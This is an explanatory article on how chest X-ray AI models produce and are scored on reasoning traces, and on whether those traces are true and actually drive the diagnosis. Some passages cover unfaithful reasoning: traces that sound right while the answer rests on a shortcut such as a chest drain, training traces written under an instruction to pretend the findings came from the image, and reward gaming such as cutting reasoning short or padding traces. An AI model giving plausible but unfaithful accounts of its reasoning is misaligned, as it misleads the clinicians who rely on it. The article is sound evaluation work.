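# Reasoning Traces in Chest X-ray AI: Whether They Support the Diagnosis and How Radiologists Judge Them

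## Three questions to ask of a model's written reasoning

A chest X-ray shows the heart, lungs, large airways, ribs and diaphragm. Doctors order one for a persistent cough, difficulty breathing, chest pain or an injury, and to check the position of a tube or other device. A radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading medical images, then writes a report. It gives the type of exam, the reason for it (the "indication") and any earlier images available for comparison, followed by the findings and the impression. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Components of a Radiology Report*, the findings cover the pertinent positives and negatives, meaning what the radiologist saw and what they looked for but did not see. The impression gives a likely diagnosis, or a short list of possible ones, and should relate to the indication.

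Some AI systems can now write out step-by-step reasoning before they draft the findings or answer a question about the image. Before taking that reasoning as an account of why the system gave its answer, readers need to check three things: whether it describes the image accurately, whether it logically supports the answer, and whether the system used it to reach the answer.

### Who writes the report

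In a teaching hospital, a resident, who is still training in radiology, usually drafts the report, and an attending, the senior radiologist, corrects and signs it. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* describes the steps in one large department. The resident dictates a first version, goes through the case with an attending, and sends a corrected preliminary report to a staff radiologist, who edits it and signs the final version. In 2017 the department introduced software that shows residents what the staff radiologists changed.

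*Evaluation of radiology residents' reporting skills using large language models* lists six kinds of changes that senior radiologists make to residents' reports: adding a missed abnormality, deleting an unimportant one, adding a negative finding, rewording a finding, correcting the interpretation or diagnosis, and proposing a further test or treatment. Hospitals differ in how much they let residents do alone. At the hospital studied in *Subspecialized radiological reporting reduces radiology report turnaround time*, experienced residents could sign X-ray reports themselves but needed a board-certified radiologist's signature for CT and MRI.

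AI drafts enter this process when the resident writes the report. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a hospital where junior physicians draft reports and senior physicians sign them. Radiologists there copied the system's report into their own reporting software, which took about three seconds, and edited it as needed. Whoever edits or signs such a draft can check any sentence against the X-ray on screen, but can't see the computation that produced the draft.

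### What a reasoning trace looks like

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision-Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CheXOne, a chest X-ray VLM from Stanford with three parts. A vision encoder converts the image into lists of numbers. A projector converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on the image, the question and everything the model has already written.

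A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. CheXOne produces one when the user asks it to reason step by step and put the final answer in a marked box. Its developers trained it partly on traces that another language model had written.

One of the published examples concerns the central airway. The question asks what specific finding appears there and offers four options:

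- A. central airway thickening
- B. focal airspace opacity, a patch of lung that looks white because something other than air fills it
- C. pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall
- D. cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart

CheXOne's trace begins by describing thickening in the central airway region as the most prominent abnormality on the X-ray. It then excludes an opacity, an effusion and an obviously enlarged heart, and concludes that central airway thickening is the best match. The last sentence adds that the appearance may fit chronic inflammation or another non-acute process. The boxed answer is A.

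To learn whether the airway really is thickened, and whether the lungs, pleura and heart are otherwise as described, someone has to look at the X-ray. Whether A follows from those statements is a matter of reading. It does follow, and a person could confirm that without seeing the image. (The remark about chronic inflammation plays no part in the choice.)

It is harder to tell whether the model answered A *because of* the sentences it had just written. Option A is the only one that mentions the central airway, which is also in the question, so a system could choose A by matching the words, without using the trace or even the X-ray. The example cannot show whether CheXOne did that. Finding out would take an experiment on the model, such as altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

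### Two invented cases

Suppose the question is whether an X-ray shows a pleural effusion on the left. In a healthy person standing upright, the diaphragm and ribs form a sharp corner, the costophrenic angle, at the lower outer edge of the lung. Fluid from an effusion collects in that corner and makes it look blunt.

**Case A – a true trace that did not produce the answer**

The X-ray shows an effusion on the left. The model writes that the left costophrenic angle is blunt and that the density there has the curved upper edge typical of fluid. It concludes that an effusion is present and answers yes. A radiologist would agree with every sentence and accept that the answer follows from them.

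The X-ray also shows a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to remove fluid. In the model's training images, a drain nearly always went with an effusion, and the drain alone was enough to make the model answer yes. It would still have answered yes if someone had changed "blunt" to "sharp" in the trace. For a patient with a drain but no fluid left, the model would wrongly answer yes again, and its trace might read just as well.

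**Case B – a false trace that did produce the answer**

The X-ray shows no effusion, and both costophrenic angles are sharp. The model writes that the left angle is blunt, infers an effusion and answers yes. If "blunt" is changed to "sharp" in the trace, the model correctly answers no. The trace therefore supports the answer and produced it, but it is wrong about the image. A radiologist who checks the left angle will find the error.

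Scoring only the answers would mark A right and B wrong, but it would miss that the answer depended on the reasoning only in B. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlation or Causation* that correct chains of thought may lead to wrong answers, and incorrect ones to right answers.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

The cases fit a diagram with three boxes: image, trace and answer. An arrow runs from the image to the trace because the model writes the trace with the image as input. Another runs from the trace to the answer because the model writes the answer afterwards and can draw on the whole trace. A third runs directly from the image to the answer because the image is still part of the input when the model writes the answer. The drain in case A affects the answer directly, while the misread angle in case B affects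 it through the trace.

Both routes can operate at once. A drain might make "yes" likely, and the written finding might make it even more likely. Editing the trace would then make "yes" less likely but would not always reverse the answer.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, drew diagrams of this kind for text-only models, with the instruction (the task description and the wording of the question) in the place that the image has here. They altered one box while holding another constant. To alter the reasoning they replaced its numbers with random digits or negated some of its statements. To alter the instruction they reworded it or added a misleading hint of the form "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. They then measured the change in accuracy, which for the reasoning they write as

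ATE = E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z)

ATE stands for average treatment effect, Z is the instruction, X the reasoning and Y the answer. do(X) means that the experimenters set the reasoning themselves instead of letting the model write it. If the difference is statistically significant, the reasoning counts as a cause of the answer. A parallel test on the instruction gives four possible structures.

| Structure | Does altering the reasoning change the answer? | Does altering the instruction change the answer? | How Bao and colleagues interpret it |
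|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons: the steps determine the answer |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The model explains: the steps accompany an answer that is already latent |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | The answer depends on the steps and on the instruction |
| Isolation | No | No | The question itself fixes the answer, or the answer is random |

A single model can fall into different rows on different tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed a causal chain on arithmetic word problems when Bao and colleagues tested it. Random digits in the reasoning cut its accuracy from 74% to 2%, and changes to the instruction made no significant difference. On sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, the same kind of change to the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, while a misleading hint in the instruction cut accuracy to 23%. The total barely depended on the digit-by-digit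 working that appeared to produce it.

The comparison with X-rays is limited because the image, unlike a misleading hint, should affect the answer. A model that goes directly from image to answer may still diagnose well, just as an experienced radiologist can recognize a large effusion at a glance. But the direct route undermines the claim that the trace accounts for the answer.

Fu and colleagues extended the experiments to models that write a long "thinking" passage before their visible steps. They concluded that a language model's behavior is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining, because each token can depend on all the text before it. The proportions vary a good deal by task. With random content in the visible steps, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 27.8% on addition, but only from 80.7% to 74.0% on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Both drops are statistically significant,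 so a yes-or-no verdict on whether the steps matter would not distinguish the two tasks.

### What the terms mean

*Factuality* is whether the statements in the trace are true of the image. Case A has it and case B does not.

*Mediation* means that the trace lies on the causal path from image to answer, so changing its content changes the answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tests this in medical VLMs by keeping the image fixed, changing one clinical detail in the model's own trace, and working out beforehand which answer the edited trace implies. For example, changing "blunt" to "sharp" changes the implied answer from yes to no. If the model then answers no, the result counts as faithful mediation. If it still answers yes, the trace and the answer count as decoupled, and any other reply counts as incoherent. This test is stricter than checking whether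 the answer changed at all, because an unstable model might change its answer for reasons unrelated to the edit.

The terms *plausibility* and *faithfulness* come from older work on explaining AI systems. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. In their view, human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility. They also warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when someone relies on it, and give the example of a judge who takes the stated grounds for a prediction of reoffending to be the real ones.

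Mediation and faithfulness overlap but are not the same. In a version of case A without the drain, the model might detect the blunt angle, and that detection might separately produce both the sentence in the trace and the answer. Editing the sentence would not change the answer, so the trace would not be a mediator, but it would still give the real ground for the answer. A trace can also mediate part of the influence on the answer but be incomplete because it omits a drain that accounted for the rest. Partial cases like this are a reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

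No standard measure of faithfulness exists. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) noted this gap and suggested that training on human feedback may work against faithful explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the problem as open, noting that researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

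"Faithfulness" also has other meanings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates reasoning faithfulness from input faithfulness, which is agreement between the output and what the user supplied. Zhang and colleagues call CheXOne's report findings "clinically faithful" based on scores against reference reports, so they mean something close to factuality.

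The main claims of the CheXOne paper are that radiologists judged the model's traces to have high clinical factuality and to causally support its final predictions. According to the paper, the model's draft reports were also comparable to or better than residents' reports in 55% of cases.

"Causal support" in the first claim is an expert rating. Radiologists saw the X-ray, the question, the trace and the answer, and rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that the trace "logically and causally supports the final answer". *Rated causal support* is therefore their judgment of whether the answer follows from the text. It does not involve altering the trace to see whether the answer changes, and a radiologist could properly give the trace in case A the top rating.

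## How chest X-ray models learn to write reasoning

Zhang and colleagues trained CheXOne in two stages from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose VLM with about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model first learned to imitate existing answers and reasoning traces. It then wrote its own traces and answers, and a reward calculated from the answers determined which of these outputs became more likely. No radiologist checked the model's reasoning in either stage.

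### Stage 1: imitating existing text

The developers combined two collections, CheXinstruct-v2 and CheXReason. CheXinstruct-v2 has 10.2 million samples from 30 public datasets and covers 36 tasks, such as identifying a disease, drafting the findings, comparing two X-rays and drawing a box around an abnormality. A typical sample has an image, a question and the correct answer. CheXReason adds 4.5 million samples that also include a reasoning trace. These cover 16 of the 36 tasks, and all their images come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports.

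For each sample, the model receives the image and the question and has to predict the target text one token at a time. The target is the trace, if there is one, followed by the answer. Training reduces

L = − Σ log f(yₗ | X, Q, y₁ … yₗ₋₁)

where X is the image, Q the question, yₗ the next token of the target, and f the probability that the model gives to that token. The sum runs over all the tokens, so most of what the model learns from a sample with a long trace and a one-letter answer is how to write the trace.

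This gives the trace some connection to the image. The model can best predict whether the next word is "blunt" or "sharp" if it detects a feature in the X-ray that distinguishes the two. But it learns to reproduce whatever the target text contains, including any mistakes and habits of phrasing.

### Traces written from the report

Qwen3-32B, a language model, wrote the 4.5 million traces. Zhang and colleagues used it with text only, so it did not see the X-rays. For each sample they gave it the radiologist's report, the question and the correct answer. Their prompt explained that another model would see only the X-ray and the question, and told Qwen3-32B to:

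- simulate that model's reasoning, step by step
- pretend that the findings came directly from the image
- avoid mentioning the report or hinting that it existed
- put the final answer in a marked box.

The method is inexpensive, and the findings should be about as reliable as the reports they come from. However, Qwen3-32B had the answer before it wrote the first step, so it could select findings that supported that answer and leave out any that pointed to a different one. The resulting trace still reads as an inference from image to answer.

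In one published training example, the question is whether disease is likely. The trace lists a right pleural effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) at the right base, followed by an inferred infection and the answer yes. It also describes the heart and the space between the lungs as "unchanged", which implies a comparison with an earlier X-ray. The question doesn't mention an earlier X-ray, so Qwen3-32B probably took the word from the report.

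The same example includes the phrase "directly observed abnormalities". CheXOne writes similar phrases. In a published comparison of two X-rays, it wrote that its conclusions came from "direct observations derived solely from the X-rays". This wording most likely comes from the instruction to Qwen3-32B to pretend, so it isn't evidence that the model looked at the image.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these traces may not fully reflect expert reasoning. They treat them as a starting point for the second stage.

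### Other ways to obtain traces

*ChestX-Reasoner* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model whose traces also come from reports, but through a more controlled procedure. GPT-4o was given the question, the correct answer and the report, and it first planned what to check. For a question about an enlarged heart, that might be the width of the heart relative to the chest. It then looked up each item in the report and recorded a normal result if the report did not mention it. Finally, it joined the results into a continuous argument. The developers discarded traces with any observation that did not match the report. They trained the model on 59,000 traces and 1.2 million samples that had only answers.

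A trace can match the report and still not support the answer. In one published case, the correct option lists five findings: an enlarged mediastinum (the space between the lungs), an enlarged heart, lung opacity, edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and support devices. The mined trace describes a normal mediastinum, a normal heart and no significant opacity, calls edema unlikely, and notes a correctly placed catheter. It then concludes that the option with all five findings is correct. Perhaps the report and the answer label disagreed, and GPT-4o had to conclude with the label. Whatever the cause, a model that imitates this trace practices giving an answer that contradicts its own reasoning.

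NVIDIA built NV-Reason-CXR-3B to write traces that resemble a radiologist's thinking during a reading. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists to think aloud as they went through each region of the X-ray, and to voice their doubts and the alternatives they considered. Each case produced 7 to 12 minutes of audio and one or two pages of text.

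Myronenko and colleagues had only 100 such cases when they trained the model, which was too few. They therefore used GPT-OSS-120b, a text model, to rewrite 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports in the same style, with the cases as examples. The rewritten reports read like a radiologist's, but GPT-OSS-120b added much of the content. One original report has five sentences of findings, on a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), a chest drain, a small effusion, an enlarged heart and a clear left side. The rewritten version adds that the trachea is open, the ribs and collarbones are not fractured, and no air is visible under the diaphragm. These additions may well be true, because radiologists often leave out normal findings, but GPT-OSS-120b could not check them against the X-ray. Myronenko and colleagues accept that the extra text adds noise and expect the volume and variety of examples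 to make up for it.

The traces in OpenMedReason, a training collection for many types of medical image, were also drafted by a model that was given the answer, but this model was given the image too. Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *OPENMEDREASON*, gave a medical VLM images from scientific articles, each with the accompanying text, a question and the correct answer. A second model, gpt-5-mini, then removed unsupported claims from the draft and rewrote it in a fixed order: the type of image, the visible evidence, its interpretation and the answer.

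### Stage 2: rewarding the outcome

CheXOne's second stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for the same image and question, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. Zhang and colleagues had the model write eight outputs at a time and always asked it for step-by-step reasoning, so each output had a trace and an answer.

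The reward has two parts, which they add together. The format reward is 1 if the output consists of reasoning followed by a boxed answer, and 0 if it does not. The task reward depends on the contents of the box:

- For a multiple-choice question, it is 1 for the correct option and 0 for any other.
- For a report, it is 1 − sigmoid(RadCliQ). RadCliQ is a score that compares the draft with the radiologist's report and is lower for a better match. The sigmoid function converts it to a number between 0 and 1.
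- For a box around an abnormality, it is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover.

GRPO then converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

Take the invented question about a left pleural effusion again, with an X-ray that does show one. Suppose the model writes these eight outputs:

| Outputs | Left costophrenic angle in the trace | Answer | Format + task reward | Advantage |
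|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Blunt (true) | Yes, in the box | 1 + 1 = 2 | +0.90 |
| 4 | Sharp (false) | Yes, in the box | 1 + 1 = 2 | +0.90 |
| 5, 6, 7 | Sharp (false) | No, in the box | 1 + 0 = 1 | −0.54 |
| 8 | Blunt (true) | Yes, but no box | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1.98 |

The mean reward is 1.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.70. Output 4 gets the same advantage as outputs 1 to 3, even though its trace is false and contradicts its answer. Output 8 has a true trace and the right diagnosis but gets the lowest advantage because of its format.

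The advantage applies to the whole output, so training makes the trace in output 4 more likely along with its answer. Two limits keep the changes small. Moving an output's probability more than 20% in the rewarded direction brings no further benefit, and training adds a small penalty for drifting from the model's earlier version.

The model learns nothing from a group of eight outputs that all earn the same reward. The developers therefore ran the stage 1 model eight times on each candidate sample from a pool of 4.2 million, and kept the 20% in each task category whose rewards varied most. They also froze the vision encoder, so this stage could improve only the projector and the language model.

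### Whether an outcome reward can improve the trace

CheXOne's reward requires reasoning to be present but does not otherwise evaluate it. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that the second training stage improves the reasoning's factuality, self-consistency (how often the model reaches the same answer when it reasons through the same question again) and causal support. To compare the stages, they report answer accuracy, which rose from 89.2% to 96.2% on ReXVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Radiologists rated traces from the finished model only, so it is unknown how much of the traces' quality came from stage 2, or whether stage 2 reduced it.

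The questions in those ratings also come from ReXVQA. The training data include about 573,000 ReXVQA questions, separate from the test questions, and none has a written trace. When the model reasons about a ReXVQA question, it uses a way of writing that it learned on other tasks and that only the outcome reward has adjusted for ReXVQA.

The developers argue that the second stage, reinforcement learning, may make a model rely less on surface correlations and more on patterns of reasoning that transfer to new cases. They cite the model's results on a dataset and on diagnostic questions that it had not trained on.

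The table suggests how rewarding answers could also improve the reasoning. The advantages add up to +0.72 for the outputs that call the angle blunt and −0.72 for those that call it sharp. On balance, training favors "blunt", the true description, even though nobody checked it, because the outputs that called the angle sharp mostly went on to answer no.

If the model had answered yes because of a chest drain, as in case A, right answers would have followed "sharp" as often as "blunt", and neither description would have become more likely on average. This method therefore improves the trace only where the answer already depends on it, and whether it does is the point in dispute. The method also improves only the statements that affect the answer, because the model isn't penalized for mistakes in the others.

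Training could also make the model better at detecting fluid, which might improve the trace and the answer separately, as in the version of case A without the drain.

Zhang and colleagues warn that models trained mainly to produce correct final predictions may learn shortcuts. Their second stage has the same risk, because a shortcut that leads to the right option earns the full reward.

### Rewards that take account of the trace

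The developers of ChestX-Reasoner and NV-Reason-CXR-3B also used GRPO after an imitation stage, but added a term for the trace.

| Model | Source of the traces | Reward for the answer | Reward for the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXOne | Reports, rewritten by a text-only model that knew the answer | Correct option, similarity to the radiologist's report, or overlap of boxes | None, beyond the required format |
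| ChestX-Reasoner | Steps that GPT-4o mined from reports, knowing the answer | Correct option, or similarity to the correct text for open questions | Share of the observations that match the report |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | Reports, rewritten in the style of 100 dictated cases | Overlap between the predicted and correct lists of abnormalities | Penalty if the output is too short |

Fan and colleagues compared versions of ChestX-Reasoner trained with and without a reward for the reasoning trace. They measured the reasoning with RadRScore, an automatic score from 0 to 1 for agreement with the report and a reference trace. Their results give the CheXOne developers some support. Training the model to imitate traces and answers brought the score to about 0.44 or 0.47, depending on whether the reported 5% gain over a version that scored 0.423 is relative or absolute. Adding a reward for answers alone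 raised the score to 0.512, and adding the reward for the trace raised it to 0.525.

Most of the gain from reinforcement learning in these figures came without the process reward, although Fan and colleagues conclude that rewarding the process is critical. The process reward is also one of the three components of RadRScore, so a small rise in the score is unsurprising.

The order of training mattered more. Skipping the imitation stage and rewarding only the answers gave a score of 0.343, about the same as the original model's 0.349. An outcome reward could refine reasoning that the model had already learned to write, but did not create it. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues similarly argue that, in their own two-stage training, reinforcement learning can achieve little if the traces in the first stage are poor.

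A model can also exploit a reward for matching the report. Fan and colleagues count a normal finding as correct if the report does not mention it, because they assume radiologists rarely miss abnormalities but often leave out what is normal. A trace with two matching observations out of four would score 0.5. Adding four unreported normal findings would raise the score to 0.75, even though the trace would describe no more of the patient's disease. They do not report whether ChestX-Reasoner learned to do this. The reward also tests only whether the observations agree with the report, not whether the answer depends on them.

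NV-Reason-CXR-3B must list which of 14 labels, such as edema or pleural effusion, apply to an X-ray. Its answer reward is the number of labels that the predicted and correct lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct list has three labels and the model gives only two of them, it earns 2/3. Myronenko and colleagues also penalize outputs shorter than 400 tokens. For example, an output of 300 tokens loses 0.25.

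They added the penalty because, without it, the model quickly learned to cut its reasoning short once the list of abnormalities was correct, and stopped describing the airways, bones and other normal structures. It could earn the reward without that part of the trace. The penalty restored the length, but because it counts tokens, it cannot show whether the restored text helps the model produce the list.

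The finished model still made at least one error of the type in case A. It reported a pneumothorax that was not there and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. Myronenko and colleagues suspect that drains and pneumothoraces often appeared together in the training data. They count the episode in favor of explicit reasoning, because a reader who knows that the diagnosis rests on a drain can dismiss the diagnosis. Here, though, the model cited the drain in reply to a follow-up question.

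## How true the reasoning is, by radiologists' ratings and automatic scores

No radiologist checked CheXOne's reasoning during training, but five board-certified radiologists rated it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also calculated automatic scores for factuality and self-consistency. All these results come from multiple-choice questions in ReXVQA, so they don't cover the traces that CheXOne writes before a draft report.

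### Five radiologists rate CheXOne's traces

The radiologists rated 250 samples, 50 from each of ReXVQA's five question types: whether a finding is present, where it is, which finding is absent, which diagnosis fits best, and questions of size and position. They saw the X-ray, question, trace and answer for each sample, and rated causal support and factuality. They rated factuality by how strongly they agreed that the trace accurately describes findings relevant to the image.

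Zhang and colleagues stretched the five-point scale to run from −10 to 10. If L is the original rating from 1 to 5, the rescaled score is

S = 5 × (L − 3)

so that "neither agree nor disagree" becomes 0, "agree" becomes 5 and "strongly agree" becomes 10. The mean was 4.9 for factuality and 4.3 for causal support. On the original scale those are 3 + 4.9/5 = 3.98 and 3 + 4.3/5 = 3.86, both just under "agree". The paper concludes that the reasoning is "tightly coupled with visual evidence", which is a strong description of an average just below 4 out of 5.

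The paper reports only these means, not the spread of the ratings. If the radiologists chose "agree" for 245 traces and the neutral option for 5, the mean would be 4.9. It would also round to 4.9 if they chose "strongly agree" for 186 traces and "strongly disagree" for 64. Nearly every trace would be acceptable in the first case, but a quarter would be badly wrong in the second.

The paper also doesn't report how closely the five radiologists agreed on the traces' factuality, although they independently rated the same samples. It reports standard deviations and a measure of agreement for the draft reports. Each trace got a single factuality rating, however many statements it contained, so one radiologist might choose "agree" for a trace with four true sentences and one false one, while another might choose "disagree" because the false sentence names the wrong lung.

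CheXOne was also the only model whose traces the radiologists rated, so its scores can't be compared with scores for another model's or a human's reasoning. The nearest comparison is from Fan and colleagues, who had radiologists use the same −10 to 10 scale to rate the reference traces in their test set, which GPT-4o had mined from reports. The traces averaged 7.83 for factuality, 7.25 for validity and 7.97 for completeness. Before releasing the test set, Fan and colleagues removed any trace that scored below 5 on any of these measures, so a trace with CheXOne's average factuality would have been removed. The comparison is rough, because the raters and questions were different and Fan and colleagues' raters also had the report and the correct answer. But it shows that radiologists are willing to use the upper part of the scale.

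The study could have tested how carefully the raters checked the text against the image by including controls, such as traces written for a different patient's X-ray or real traces with "left" changed to "right". Much lower factuality ratings for these would be good evidence that the other ratings reflect the image and not just fluent wording.

Testing whether a trace causally supports the answer requires a different control, such as the same trace followed by a different answer. In the central airway example, the first sentence of the trace names the finding in option A, so the answer follows almost automatically, whatever the rest of the trace contains.

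Finally, the paper doesn't separate the ratings for right and wrong answers. CheXOne's error rates on the five question types were 5.3%, 6.9%, 1.2%, 4.9% and 11.7%, so a sample with 50 of each should contain about 15 wrong answers. These are too few to affect the mean rating much, but they matter most to a radiologist who might rely on the model. If their traces were rated poorly, weak reasoning could alert the radiologist to a wrong answer, but if they were rated as highly as the rest, the model's mistakes come with convincing arguments.

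### Comparing models with human reasoning

Some of these comparisons exist for other models. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected 103,592 reasoning traces on 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 people in 71 countries. The abstract calls them all radiologists, but 232 were residents, 47 were fellows (doing further specialist training after residency) and 222 were attending or staff radiologists.

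The contributors reasoned aloud while moving the cursor over the part of the X-ray they were discussing. Software transcribed their speech, and they corrected the transcript. A form prompted them to cover image quality, devices, observations, sources of uncertainty, final findings, changes since earlier X-rays and recommended follow-up. The median trace was 117 words long and took 5.3 minutes.

Sharma and colleagues then chose 300 of these X-rays, half of them normal, and had three VLMs write traces in the same format. Three attending radiologists who had not contributed to the dataset rated the human and model traces without knowing the source. The factuality score depended on the number of hallucinations, meaning findings that are not in the image: 5 for none, 4 for one minor hallucination, 3 for one or two, 2 for three or four, and 1 for more than five. Counting hallucinations is a more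 definite task than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement about the whole trace.

| Source of the trace | Factuality | Correct location | Causal support | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXthought contributors | 4.88 | 4.88 | 4.84 | 4.67 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.19 | 3.79 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 4.12 | 4.34 | 3.99 | 4.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.83 | 3.50 | 4.26 | 4.03 |

The human traces scored highest on every measure, with the widest gaps in factuality and location. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than MedGemma 1.5 for causal support but lower for factuality, so a trace's findings can support its diagnosis well even when more of them are invented. The two general-purpose models scored lower for location on abnormal X-rays than on normal ones, with GPT 5.2 falling from 4.20 to 3.42 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.07 to 2.96.

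The three raters agreed well. Gwet's AC2, which measures agreement corrected for chance and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

The gap between the human and model traces probably overstates how much better the contributors reasoned from the X-ray alone. The models received only the image, while the software let contributors open the original radiology report after about two minutes. At least three-quarters of the human traces took 2.5 minutes or more, so most contributors could read the report before they finished. A panel of 20 radiologists had also reviewed the human traces.

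Access to the report may also help explain why the human traces scored a perfect 5.00 for factuality on abnormal X-rays. Readers in the full dataset often disagreed about what an X-ray showed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.92 for pneumothorax and 0.90 for pleural effusion, but only 0.44 for lung opacity and 0.30 for pneumonia. It is therefore easier to judge whether a trace is true for some findings than for others. A radiologist who rates "this is pneumonia" as false may be one of many who would have read the X-ray differently.

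This comparison did not include CheXOne. CheXOne's factuality score of 3.98 can't be ranked against GPT 5.2's 4.19, because one score measures agreement with a statement and the other is based on a count of hallucinations.

### High ratings for wrong answers

Sharma and colleagues also trained several versions of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open general-purpose VLM, and had three radiologists rate the models' reasoning. We can compare these ratings with how often each model identified the right findings. The results below are for X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, half of which were again normal.

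| Model | Trained on | Accuracy | Factuality | Causal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXthought-VLM | Human traces and cursor positions | 59.0% | 4.63 | 4.68 |
| CheXthought-CoT | Human traces | 40.3% | 4.36 | 4.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | No further training | 29.7% | 3.00 | 4.29 |
| Synthetic-CoT | Traces written by GPT 5.2 | 21.7% | 3.65 | 3.38 |

The untrained model identified the disease in only 1.3% of the abnormal X-rays, but its causal support averaged 4.29 out of 5. When a model overlooks the disease, its reasoning can still consistently support a normal result. The rating guide gives "sharp costophrenic angles, therefore no effusion" as an example of good support, and that inference is sound even if the angles in the X-ray are blunt.

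CheXthought-CoT's high factuality ratings are harder to reconcile with its accuracy. They averaged 4.36, which should mean about one minor hallucination or none per trace, but the model classified only 35.3% of the normal X-rays correctly, which suggests that it reported disease in many of the others. The raters may have been lenient. The accuracy figures may also be too low, because simple text-matching rules extracted the findings from the traces and may have misread some of them.

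CheXOne and Synthetic-CoT both learned from traces written by another model, but CheXOne's traces came from radiologists' reports, while Synthetic-CoT's came from GPT 5.2's own interpretations of the X-rays, including any mistakes. Synthetic-CoT's low score therefore doesn't necessarily count against CheXOne.

### Counting the terms that a trace shares with the report

The automatic factuality score for CheXOne replaces the rater with the radiologist's report. A program called RadGraph-XL picks out the clinical and anatomical terms, or entities, in the trace and in the report. The score is the share of the trace's entities that also occur in the report:

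S_f = |entities in trace ∩ entities in report| / |entities in trace|

On 500 ReXVQA questions, 100 of each type, CheXOne scored 0.173 (95% confidence interval 0.155 to 0.191), meaning the report contained only about one in six of the entities in CheXOne's trace. This was the highest score among the four models tested, though ChestX-Reasoner performed comparably.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the score is deliberately strict, because reports often summarize the final findings and leave out the intermediate steps. In the central airway example, suppose the report mentions only thickening of the central airway. The trace also mentions airspace opacity, pleural effusion, cardiomegaly and chronic inflammation, so two of its six entities match and it would score 0.33 even if every statement in it were true.

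The human traces in CheXthought support this explanation. When the original report listed a pneumothorax, only 55% of the contributors' traces did too, and for pneumonia only 37% did. In 23% of all traces, the contributor expressed confidence but disagreed with the report. Sharma and colleagues point out that the report is one reader's interpretation and may be wrong, so a mismatch with it is weak evidence that a trace is false.

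A match is weak evidence that a trace is true, as the paper's own example of the score shows. The example involves a PICC line, a thin tube that doctors insert through a vein in the arm and thread towards the heart. According to the report, the line has gone up into the right internal jugular vein in the neck. In the trace, its tip is in the superior vena cava, the large vein that leads into the heart and the usual place for the tip. Anyone who relied on the trace would think the misplaced line was correctly placed.

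| Entity in the trace | In the report? |
|---|---|
| PICC line | Yes |
| Tip | Yes |
| Superior vena cava | No: the report has "right internal jugular vein" |

Two of these three entities match, which gives a score of 0.67, though the full score may differ because the published lists are shortened. This is nearly four times CheXOne's average and twice the airway trace's score. The formula compares entities individually and does not measure the relation between them, so mentioning a tip raises the score even though the trace gives the wrong vein for it.

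CheXOne's score of 0.173 therefore doesn't mean that five-sixths of what it writes is invented. But both shared vocabulary and correct claims raise the score, so CheXOne's lead over the other models is not good evidence that its reasoning is more accurate.

### Scoring whole findings

RadRScore, which Fan and colleagues developed with ChestX-Reasoner, avoids part of this problem by comparing whole observations. GPT-4o extracts phrases such as "no enlarged heart" from the trace, so the score can distinguish a finding from its absence. It then looks for observations with the same meaning in the report and in a reference trace. RadRScore is the mean of three proportions:

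- **Factuality:** the share of the model's observations that match the report
- **Completeness:** the share of the reference trace's observations that the model also made
- **Effectiveness:** the share of the model's observations that also occur in the reference trace.

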